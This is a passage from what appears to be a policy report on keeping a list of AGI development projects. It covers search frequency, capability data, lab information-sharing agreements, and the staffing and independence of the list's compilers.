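A six-month interval between full searches would match the reports that Remler recommends. Between searches, the maintainers could update the map after events such as a merger, the loss of several senior researchers or a new military contract. They would also need to revise their search terms often, because developers that wanted to avoid attention could stop using the word AGI.

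Capability data would fill a gap that Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged in their survey. They wanted future researchers to examine each project's past performance and the promise of its technical approach, partly because several projects with similar abilities might start a risky race. Benchmarks could provide some of this information for large developers. Many small projects have no comparable results, so the list should record their capability as unknown rather than low.

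The most useful information may be inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues think the best early sign of rapid progress is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' estimates of this would be far less reliable than the laboratories' own records. A laboratory may not want to share those records if its competitors keep theirs private, so Sarma and colleagues suggest industry-wide commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments. The maintainers of a list might then receive figures in a standard form, or at least learn from a regulator whether a company had crossed an agreed threshold. New York's confidential risk summaries could also help, but only if state law let the maintainers see them.

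This work would require permanent staff. The CSET watchboard would have needed about 11 people to follow China alone, so a worldwide list would probably need more, even with AI doing some of the searching and translation. Governments or charitable foundations would be better funders than the developers. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The list's compilers should be independent too, because a company that paid for the list would have an interest in how its rivals were described.
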